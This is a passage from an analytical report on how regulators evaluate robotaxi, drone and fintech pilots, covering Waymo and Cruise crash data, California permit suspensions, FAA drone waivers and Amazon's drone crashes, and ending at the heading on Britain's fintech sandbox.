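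Waymo has since applied the same method to a much longer record, the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The company counts all crashes, whoever was at fault, and compares them with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and raises the injury rate for human-driven cars to allow for unreported crashes.

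| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are approximate. They are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and assume the human crash rate is exactly right, so they account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

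Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They studied about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo had 64 crashes that they considered reportable or possibly reportable. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 60% and 76%. Injury crashes fell by 81%, according to Streetsblog USA (2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

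A pilot of 100,000 miles could not have produced any of these results, because even human drivers average fewer than one injury crash over that distance. Waymo says it now drives millions of miles a week, so its fleet probably covers 50,000 miles in a few hours.

In San Francisco, Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, its best result in any city. Yet the IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. A likely explanation is that the human records for San Francisco leave out many minor crashes that the researchers counted for Waymo. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison because people report them more consistently.

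### Criticisms of the comparison

Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Waymo can answer the point about old cars with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. The study found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for all human-driven cars, so new safety features explain very little of the difference.

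Another criticism is that a robotaxi often has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo drove nearly half of its California miles in the third quarter of 2026 without passengers (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang compared the more serious crashes of driverless cars and human drivers, and found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers'. When Jang included only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between the two groups.

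Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a strong reply. As a rough estimate, if every Waymo car had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in the proportion Jang found, Waymo's injury rate would be about 1.05 per million miles, still 72% below the human rate, so empty cars explain only part of the measured benefit.

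The criticism that nearly all the evidence depends on Waymo is harder to answer. Teoh and colleagues chose their own method, but they used Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The Drive called the limitations of the data "the real takeaway" from their study. Waymo notes that NHTSA can investigate incomplete reports, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat its calculations. The insurance study also offers some reassurance, because people who suffer damage have their own reasons to file a claim. Even so, a regulator should collect mileage itself and audit it. California's 2026 rules require companies to report mileage, which should also make it possible to judge Waymo's competitors.

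The results also combine many versions of the software. An average over 271 million miles is good evidence about the programme as a whole, but a new release could perform worse for some time before the average changed noticeably. Waymo relies on its safety case to assess each release before deploying it.

### What remains too rare to judge

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. Combining deaths with serious injuries gives enough crashes to compare, but it can't show whether deaths fell as much as serious injuries.

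Some types of crash are also too rare for a reliable comparison with human drivers. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 13 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed. They had 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Results for a single city can look more certain than they are. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, which its charts show as a 100% reduction. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no such crashes.

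There is hardly any evidence for some driving conditions. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven too few miles on them, and it has since had to restrict its freeway service. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

Crash rates leave out harms that involve no collision, such as a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine. California's 2026 rules address these harms by requiring companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Reports of immobilised vehicles should eventually show how often such problems occur.

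### The Zoox exemption and Britain's permits

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal design standards were written for cars with human drivers, so Zoox needed an exemption to use it in a commercial service. In July 2026, NHTSA granted a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and the agency can change the conditions during that time.

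Unlike California, which requires a minimum amount of testing, the Zoox exemption limits the number of vehicles. If each vehicle drove 40,000 miles a year, 2,500 of them would cover 100 million miles, enough to measure injury crashes precisely but also enough to hurt many people if the vehicle were unsafe. NHTSA therefore needs the power to change the exemption's conditions, but that power will be useful only if the agency reviews the results while the fleet is still small.

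British officials judge each application for a pilot permit individually instead of requiring a fixed mileage. Their standard is a competent and careful human driver, which partly answers the objection that the average driver is too low a bar. But nobody has measured how often competent and careful drivers crash. Officials could require a pilot's crash rate to be well below the average for all drivers, or they could examine individual incidents and ask what a careful driver would have done. Only the second method is practical for a small pilot, because it can use near misses as well as crashes.

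## Robotaxi permits suspended or restricted after approval

California's DMV has issued five deployment permits for automated vehicles. It suspended Cruise's in 2023 and never restored it. It restricted Waymo's in November 2026. The other three companies have kept their permits, but they operate under much tighter limits or have just begun operating.

### The five deployment permits

In March 2025, Mercedes-Benz, Nuro and Waymo held deployment permits (California DMV, 2025). Cruise had already lost its permit. The list updated on 5 November 2026 includes the same three companies and Zoox (California DMV, 2026).

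Neither list gives issue dates. Cruise and Waymo received permits to carry passengers in September 2021 (Hawkins, *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers*). Zoox's permit is probably only months old, because the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a June hearing, counted only three companies that had ever received a driverless deployment permit. Those must have been Cruise, Nuro and Waymo. The paper put the number with a current permit at "one or two", so the legislature's staff lacked a reliable count.

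| Company | What the permit covers | Earliest dated record | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Driverless rides in San Francisco | September 2021 | Suspended 24 October 2023, never restored |
| Waymo | Much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, at all speeds and in all weather | September 2021, with safety drivers | Widened 21 November 2025; freeways excluded 11 November 2026 |
| Nuro | Two Bay Area counties, at 25 to 35 mph in fair weather | March 2025 | None listed |
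| Mercedes-Benz | Certain freeways in daytime, up to 40 mph, with a person ready to take over | March 2025 | None listed |
| Zoox | Robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals | November 2026 | None listed |

Two of the five permits (40%) later lost some or all of their scope. With so few permits, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

The permits also differ too much for a percentage to mean much. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so it had far more opportunities for something to go wrong than a company that had just started. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, Zoox was still carrying only employees and their families and friends in Santa Monica, and only early riders in San Francisco.

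The number of suspensions and restrictions also depends on how willing regulators are to act. During a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In May the company issued a recall because its cars could drive into flooded roads. As of June, the DMV had taken no action against Waymo's permit over any of these events.

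### Suspended testing permits

By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A tiny rounding error could cause one of the car's diagnostic checks to falsely indicate that the car was in the wrong place. The automation shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

The DMV suspended Pony.ai's permit and later restored it on condition that a safety driver was present. It then suspended the permit again over violations involving the test drivers, and later restored it. The first suspension is a good example of a test stage working as intended. The fault came from a rare combination of errors that few people would have thought to look for, and the federal recall that followed covered only three vehicles.

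Cruise lost its driverless testing permit along with its deployment permit. At least eight companies have held driverless testing permits, so at most a quarter of them have had one suspended. This sample is also too small to give a useful rate.

Most companies that stopped testing did so without any sanction. The number with permits to test with a safety driver fell from a peak of 58 to 26 in October 2026. Some may have run out of money, merged or moved to another state, and others may have found that their cars were not good enough. A count of suspensions leaves out companies that gave up for that last reason, even though their tests revealed a problem.

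### How Cruise lost its permits

City officials had complained about driverless cars long before Cruise's most serious crash. In January 2023, SFCTA asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout San Francisco. Its letter described 911 calls about automated vehicles that drove erratically or blocked traffic, in some cases for hours. The incidents were concentrated on downtown streets, bus routes and the streets with the most severe crashes. SFCTA thought the reports covered only a fraction of the stoppages, because most happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

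In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service at all hours. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It considered either step too drastic and instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking the person into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

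The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites two grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented information about its technology's safety. For the driverless testing permit, it cites an unreasonable risk to the public and the need for immediate action. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

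The misrepresentation concerned a video of the crash. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, Cruise faced claims that it had paused the video before the part that showed the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit and told the company how to apply for reinstatement, although the committee describes the permit as revoked. The difference had little practical effect because Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it, and the robotaxi service closed for good. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* still lists three Cruise passenger permits as suspended.

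### What testing could have shown about Cruise

The blocked streets were foreseeable, because the cars had been stopping in traffic throughout the pilot. These failures were frequent enough to measure even in a small fleet, but California didn't require companies to report them, and the DMV learned of them from social media and news reports. Under the April 2026 rules, a company must now report how long each immobilised car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

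The dragging was much harder to discover on the road because it required one car to throw a person in front of another. Cruise had reported about 750,000 driverless miles in San Francisco. If such a collision happened once every 10 million miles, there would have been only a 7% chance of one occurring in that distance.

Engineers could still have tested for this failure by placing a dummy under or against a car on a closed track and checking whether the car stayed still, or by simulating hundreds of collisions in which the sensors lose sight of the victim. An official reviewing a safety case could ask what the car does after it hits someone. Asking such questions is a better way to find rare failures than driving more miles, but someone has to think of the scenario first.

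No test would have shown how Cruise would describe the crash to the DMV. The DMV depended on the company for footage and data, as it had for most of the evidence behind the original approval. Once it found that Cruise had misrepresented one crash, it had reason to doubt the rest of the company's record. A regulator can reduce this dependence by requiring the complete, unedited footage and vehicle logs within a fixed time after any serious crash.

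The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous Cruise's cars were. If the company had shown the DMV the whole video immediately, the DMV might have suspended the permits sooner on safety grounds alone, or accepted a software fix and a smaller fleet. We can't tell which from the DMV's stated grounds, because they combine safety and honesty.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problem was in one narrow area, and the company reported it in some detail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of April to June. The DMV's statement and news reports cover the later events.

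| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Waymo announces freeway rides, at first for selected riders |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
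| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 30 July | Waymo announces the return of public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways |

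No injuries or collisions were reported from the 13 work-zone entries in April and May, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, and Waymo said the same of the later ones on US 101. The entries were still frightening. In a post reproduced in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), one passenger wrote in May that the car had driven through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from the police.

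Sixteen entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 17%. They were not independent, because all 16 happened on four dates, so the evidence is closer to four trials than to 16.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, and neither, for the most part, would the reports that California now requires from commercial operators. A car that drives into a closed lane has not crashed, become stuck or detected a system failure. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking, but these cars braked too little. A regulator that wants to know about these events needs to require reports of them specifically, for example whenever a car enters a closed road. Otherwise it has to rely on the company, the police or a passenger to tell it about them.

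### Why earlier testing missed the failure

Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that its cars had driven on California freeways for years before the public launch (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The launch was gradual, with freeway access for a select group of riders, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). Yet the first entry described in the recall report came five months after the launch.

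Waymo's account doesn't explain why its tests missed the fault. One plausible reason is that active closures make up a small part of freeway driving, so a long and successful record may contain little evidence about them. Suppose test cars met 100 difficult closures and handled them all. They could still fail at 3% of such closures, and a commercial fleet that met 1,000 of them might drive into 30.

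Safety drivers may also have hidden the problem by taking over as the car approached the cones. If engineers counted those takeovers as ordinary caution, they would have missed the test's most useful result.

The software may also have changed between the tests and the launch. The recall covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026, when Waymo surely released many versions. Someone would need to test each version at closures to know when the fault appeared.

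The published terms of California's permit did not require separate evidence about work zones. By March 2025, the permit already allowed Waymo to drive at "all speeds" and in all conditions. Terms this broad can easily cover situations that nobody has examined closely. A better permit would list rare but dangerous situations, such as closed lanes, emergency scenes and police directing traffic, and require evidence for each.

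### Why the fixes did not hold

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs into planned closures. The company's safety committee reviewed the incidents the day after the last one and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. A month later in the Bay Area, cars drove between cones from the neighbouring lane, in some cases because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A measure aimed at the Phoenix mistakes would not necessarily prevent those in the Bay Area.

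The more extensive June update helped cars recognize work zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help cars that had entered one.

Several of these safeguards depend on the car recognising a work zone, and it will not slow down for one it fails to recognise. Better information about planned closures helps only if it is complete and current. The update also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. That improvement may not have applied on 6 November, when police were holding back traffic on an open freeway. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the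 car to slow it down.

The five weeks between the first resumed freeway driving and the return of public rides were probably too short to establish that the update worked. Work-zone entries had occurred on three dates in the 188 days between the launch and the May pause. If the update had made no difference and Waymo had driven as much as before, the chance of no entries would still have been 57% over five weeks and 21% from 30 July to 5 November. Waymo would have needed about six months without an entry to reject, with 95% confidence, the possibility that nothing had changed.

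This calculation is rough because the amount of freeway driving varied and three dates are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The update may well have prevented many entries, but waiting for a failure to recur on the road is a slow way to check a repair. Waymo could learn more in a week by testing the update on hundreds of different closures, on a track and in simulation, including layouts that the engineers who wrote it had never seen.

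Waymo also seems to have decided for itself when the repair was good enough. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) quotes a DMV statement that refers to "a prior restriction" after the May entries without saying who imposed it. According to the recall report, Waymo's own safety committee imposed the May restriction, and the legislature's paper of 8 June mentions no DMV action against the company. The DMV may have been involved informally, but there is no sign that Waymo needed its permission to return.

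Other approvals continued in the meantime. The DMV had extended Waymo's permit to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas on 21 November 2025, nine days after the freeway launch announcement, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The CPUC (2026) approved the passenger safety plan for that expansion effective 14 August 2026, two months after the recall. Expanding on city streets while fixing a freeway fault is defensible, but each agency was reviewing a different part of the service, and a regulator that sees a recall should ask whether the same weakness could matter in the new areas.

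### Suspension compared with restriction

The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict part of Waymo's permission to operate, which it had no formal power to do with Cruise. The 11 November order barring Waymo from California freeways applies to both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the order can be lifted. The DMV will review that evidence before deciding, and has set no deadline. Waymo has also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, but still carries passengers on ordinary streets.

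The Waymo order's restriction by road type suits a fault that is most dangerous at freeway speed, because it keeps the whole fleet out of that situation. Halving Cruise's fleet, by contrast, reduced the number of cars that could block a fire engine but left each remaining car just as likely to do so.

It also preserves most of the service's benefits. On ordinary streets, Waymo reports about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers have. If that comparison is right and a full suspension sent its passengers back to human-driven cars, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles they travelled. The DMV had no comparable evidence about Cruise, so the known harm from suspending it was smaller.

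A regulator can impose a partial restriction sooner than a full suspension because it is less drastic. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit five days after the second November incident. With Cruise, more than two months passed between the disruptions in August 2023 and the suspension, and a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during that time. However, the DMV already had its new powers when seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in May, and it did not formally restrict the permit until the problem recurred. The November order also did not become public for six days, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which reported it on 17 November.

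Restricting a permit by road type would have been a poor response to Cruise's misrepresentation. If a regulator can't trust a company's account of a crash, it can't be confident that the company's cars are safe on any type of road. Full suspension is also better when nobody understands a fault well enough to say where it might recur.

The boundary between freeways and city streets is imperfect even for Waymo, because road crews also close lanes on city streets, where cars are slower but workers and pedestrians may be closer. The recall covered only vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving, and the DMV's order does not cover city work zones. Before it lifts the restriction, the department should ask how often the cars enter closed lanes on city streets.

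Collecting the required evidence will be difficult. Waymo can still test on California freeways with a trained specialist in the car, but if the specialist always stops the car from entering a closure, no one can see what it would have done. The DMV could ask for logs of each takeover near a closure and set up its own closures on a test track without telling Waymo the layouts in advance.

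## What drone exemptions and waivers show

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has allowed commercial drone flights by special permission since 2014. It has granted thousands of these permissions and run two national pilot programmes, partly to learn what general rules to write. Government auditors have repeatedly found that the agency inspected few operators and made poor use of the flight data that operators sent in.

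### From exemptions to a general rule

The first permissions were exemptions under Section 333 of a 2012 law, which let some drones fly without the airworthiness certificate that aircraft normally need. The FAA began granting them in September 2014 and had issued more than 5,500 by August 2016, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. Early reviews took up to 215 days. In 2015 the FAA brought in contractors, who used a template to process requests that closely resembled earlier ones. Monthly exemptions rose from 34 that March to 314 in May.

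Part 107, a general rule for drones under 55 pounds, took effect in August 2016. Operators no longer need individual permission for ordinary commercial flights, but they have to keep the drone in sight and give way to all other aircraft. They can apply for a waiver to depart from the rule. In 2021, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the FAA amended Part 107 to allow certain flights over people and at night, which had previously needed waivers.

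The Integration Pilot Program ran from 2017 to October 2020. State, local and tribal governments took part with private drone companies, and nine lead participants represented 36 operating environments, according to the FAA (2021). Its successor, BEYOND, focuses on flights beyond the operator's sight. Congress has extended BEYOND to 2029, and its second phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

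The FAA intends its new rule, Part 108, to allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Congress set a deadline of September 2024 for a proposal and required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal's publication (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA published its proposal almost 11 months late, on 7 August 2025, and sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still under way when the deadline for the final rule passed on 7 December (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a final rule appears, the FAA will keep reviewing applications for waivers and exemptions.

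| Step | Dates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Section 333 exemptions | From September 2014 | Over 5,500 by August 2016 |
| Part 107 waivers for flights beyond sight | From August 2016 | 190 by October 2024, over 1,000 by December 2025 |
| Integration Pilot Program | 2017 to 2020 | Nine lead participants |
| BEYOND | From October 2020, extended to 2029 | Eight lead participants in the first phase |
| Part 108 | Proposed August 2025 | Not final on 8 December 2026 |

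The two waiver figures come from McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025) and *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If both count the same thing, the FAA granted at least four times as many waivers in 14 months as in the previous eight years. McNabb also gives a much larger number, 26,870 "approvals" for flights beyond the pilot's sight in 2023 alone. That figure must include something other than waivers, so it is a poor measure of how many operators the FAA has vetted.

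### What applicants had to show

An applicant for a Section 333 exemption named the drone, described the planned flights and explained why they would not reduce safety. The FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether applicants understood the conditions or could meet them. One operator flew a mile from a major airport, although his permission barred flights within five nautical miles without a formal agreement. He told the FAA that he had not read and understood his exemption. Auditors also found an operator flying without the required pilot's licence. They visited only four of the FAA's 77 field offices and chose them because drone activity there was high, so these cases do not show how common violations were.

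A drone exemption restricted the kind of flying an operator could do but put few limits on where. Federal regulators capped the number of vehicles under Zoox's robotaxi exemption, whereas a drone operator with an exemption could fly below 400 feet almost anywhere in the country except near airports. One operator flew in 12 locations across six states in a month. The FAA's rulemaking office kept only a mailing address for each exemption holder, often a lawyer's, and local inspectors received no notice of most flights in their area.

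The FAA was stricter with waivers. It had refused 73% of requests for operations such as flying over people or beyond the pilot's sight, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018). The auditors linked the refusals to the agency's struggle to get enough information from applicants and to explain what it wanted. Some of the refused flights may have been safe, so the refusal rate does not measure how much danger the FAA prevented.

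An applicant who wants to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight must explain how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO found that most approved waivers rely on receiving ADS-B, a radio signal that broadcasts an aircraft's position. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to carry the equipment, and some military and police aircraft may fly with it switched off. The FAA has also approved cameras, microphones and ground radar, which can detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. Pilots' groups want every drone to carry a second system that can do this. One drone company objected that the extra weight would make a collision more dangerous.

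A drone that relies only on ADS-B could complete thousands of flights without showing how it would cope with a glider that does not broadcast. The number of flights matters much less here than the number of encounters with such aircraft, which may be close to zero.

### Flights with somebody watching

Most trial flights beyond visual line of sight still had a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the drone or the surrounding sky and can warn the operator. The observer creates the same problem as a safety driver in a robotaxi.

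BEYOND recorded 70,563 flights in its first phase, 48,383 of them beyond the operator's sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*, an account of an audit from June 2025. Fewer than 763 of the flights beyond sight took place without a visual observer. If a given type of failure had never occurred in the 48,383 flights, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about one in 16,000 flights. For flights without an observer, the bound could be no lower than one in 254.

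A sister group of partnerships recorded another 85,753 flights, 94% of them beyond sight, and none without an observer. Operators and regulators had both expected more, but BEYOND's participants as a group met only one of its six operational targets. One target was for each lead participant to complete eight flights without an observer in a month and then increase the number. Three of the eight partly met it, and one reached what the auditors considered scalable operation. Participants blamed a lack of drone traffic management systems, and half of them said the targets did not suit their plans.

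McNabb reports that two lead participants made 95% of the flights beyond visual line of sight, so most of the evidence concerns a few types of operation in a few places. The figure of 763 may also be wrong, since the FAA's records showed one operator using visual observers on flights that the operator said had none. A mistake of that kind matters more than a small error in the total, because BEYOND most needed to test flying without observers.

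### The dispute over right of way

Under Part 107, drones must always give way to crewed aircraft. The FAA's Part 108 proposal would instead require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones, with exceptions including aircraft near airports and over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) attributes the rule's delay to this provision, and the FAA reopened public comment on it in January 2026.

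The proposal would fill the gap left by ADS-B by making the aeroplane's pilot responsible for avoiding the drone. But small drones are hard to see from a cockpit, and the trial programmes provide little evidence that pilots would see them in time. When an observer on the ground warns the drone's operator about an approaching aeroplane, the flight tests how well the observer and operator respond, but not whether the aeroplane's pilot would have seen the drone.

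The FAA had raised a similar objection after an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that aircraft without the equipment yield to drones. The agency told GAO that this overlooked the limitations of low-flying aircraft that lack it. The FAA's proposed rule adds a cheap portable transmitter that a glider pilot could carry to keep the right of way. In tests of portable devices in 2024, the signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit the device sat, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could compound. Although the tests were fairly small, their results are more relevant to the proposed rule than another 10,000 deliveries would be.

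### Whether the FAA used the data

Holders of Section 333 exemptions had to file monthly reports on their aircraft, locations and incidents. The reports went to the FAA's air traffic division, which did not routinely analyse them or share them with the inspections division. For four months, one operator's reports showed that it was flying at night, against the terms of its exemption. Nobody acted until an inspector asked for the reports while looking into a complaint. Stricter reporting rules would not have helped, because the FAA already had the evidence.

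The current system collects more detail about problems than about ordinary flights. The FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a filing that justifies the paperwork, describes two main reports from operators. A monthly report gives total flights for each drone or permission. An anomaly report covers an event that requires corrective action but is less serious than an accident or incident, or one in which the drone leaves its permitted area. Together they give an overall rate of anomalies. But if ten drones lose their radio link in strong wind, the monthly total doesn't show whether there were 20 flights in strong wind or 2,000.

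Few operators file these reports. Among Part 107 waivers, only those the FAA considers medium or high risk require them. The agency expected about 15 operators to submit the main monthly report, whereas 134 held waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight in October 2024. It assumed each of the 15 would file five anomaly reports a year, or 75 in total.

The FAA says it has used the reports to calculate how often anomalies occur, identify the most common types and judge which precautions work. Auditors have been less impressed:

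- In 2020, GAO recommended that the agency plan how to analyse data from its drone test sites. The FAA later took steps to do so, according to GAO's *Drones* (2023).
- The DOT Office of Inspector General (2022) found that planning and data requirements had hindered the Integration Pilot Program, and that some of the same problems remained in BEYOND.
- The June 2025 audit found that the FAA was not using comprehensive data to inform its rules. Different offices held different records, and staff had assigned some operators to the wrong programme.
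- In March 2026, GAO reported that the FAA had written a formal process for learning lessons but still did not analyse data from its waiver reviews for them.

The FAA did learn from the pilots. In its Part 108 proposal, the agency drew on a trial in North Texas in which several delivery companies shared airspace, and concluded that the industry could run many parts of a drone traffic system itself. The FAA also cut the time needed to certify a delivery company from an average of two and a half years to between six and eight months. Of the three purposes of a pilot, the drone programmes seem to have done most to help companies reach the market, less to help the FAA write rules, and least to measure safety.

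### Amazon's delivery drones

Amazon's delivery service went through many of these steps. The FAA gave the company an air carrier certificate in August 2020, but its drones were far from ready for wide use. In 2021 they crashed five times in four months at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. That June, a drone's motor shut off as the drone moved from vertical to forward flight. The drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned roughly 25 acres.

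Amazon began drone deliveries in Lockeford, California, and College Station, Texas, in December 2022, and had made only about 100 by May 2023. Even if none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3%. In May 2024 the FAA allowed the company to fly beyond the operator's sight in College Station, and that November Amazon began deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, with a new model, the MK30.

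In December 2024, two MK30s crashed at the test site within minutes of each other in light rain. After a software update, their laser sensors had become more likely to misread rain. The software registered that the drones had landed and cut the motors in mid-air. Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 and resumed them about two months later, after the FAA approved changes to how the drones measure altitude. The company said it had paused mainly because of a separate problem with dust in Arizona.

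On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, minutes apart. Amazon paused its service there and resumed within days. Both pairs of crashes were clustered failures. A company can limit such clusters by automatically grounding nearby drones after the first crash. Calculating a crash rate from the four crashes would also require the number of MK30 flights over the same period.

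The December crashes also show why a new model or software version needs its own evidence. Amazon had been delivering packages for two years by then, but mostly with an older drone that had a physical switch to detect contact with the ground. The MK30 had no such switch, so the older model's successful landings were weak evidence that the new one would not mistake rain for the ground.

### Changes to permissions

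Amazon itself paused its service in both cases, so a count of permissions that the regulator suspended or revoked would miss both pauses.

The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that by April 2016 the FAA had begun 30 enforcement actions against drone operators of all kinds, including people with no permission at all, and had collected $22,805 in penalties. Over the same period the FAA sent at least 625 educational letters, because its policy was to teach operators the rules before punishing them. The 2016 audit gives no figure for exemptions that the FAA narrowed, suspended or revoked, and the published summaries of the 2018 and 2022 audits give none for waivers.

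Dividing 30 by 5,500 exemptions would give a meaningless rate, because many of the offenders never held an exemption and a warning or fine does not necessarily change an exemption. Without a count of changed permissions, drones cannot be compared with the 32% of new drugs that had a later safety event, or with the two of California's five robotaxi permits that were restricted or suspended.

The FAA rarely looked for violations, so a low count would not be reassuring. In 2018 the auditors found that the FAA had inspected few operators, and recommended that field offices inspect a sample of commercial operators over two years. The FAA objected to two more years of sample inspections but agreed to add other drone oversight tasks to its programme, according to Unmanned Aerial's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions*.

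Random inspections would have provided the missing evidence cheaply. If inspectors had visited 60 randomly chosen waiver holders and found all of them following their terms, the upper bound on the share of violators would have been about 5%. With 300 visits and no violations, it would have been 1%. Inspectors could not have watched every flight, but they could have compared each operator's flight logs with its waiver and monthly reports. They would probably have caught the operator who flew at night for four months.

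## What fintech sandboxes show about consumer harm

In June 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology, or fintech. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's ten-year review, and some US states now run similar schemes for AI. The FCA follows each firm closely during its test, unlike the FAA with its drone operators. But the FCA has published much more about how the firms fared than about what happened to their customers.

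### How the British sandbox works

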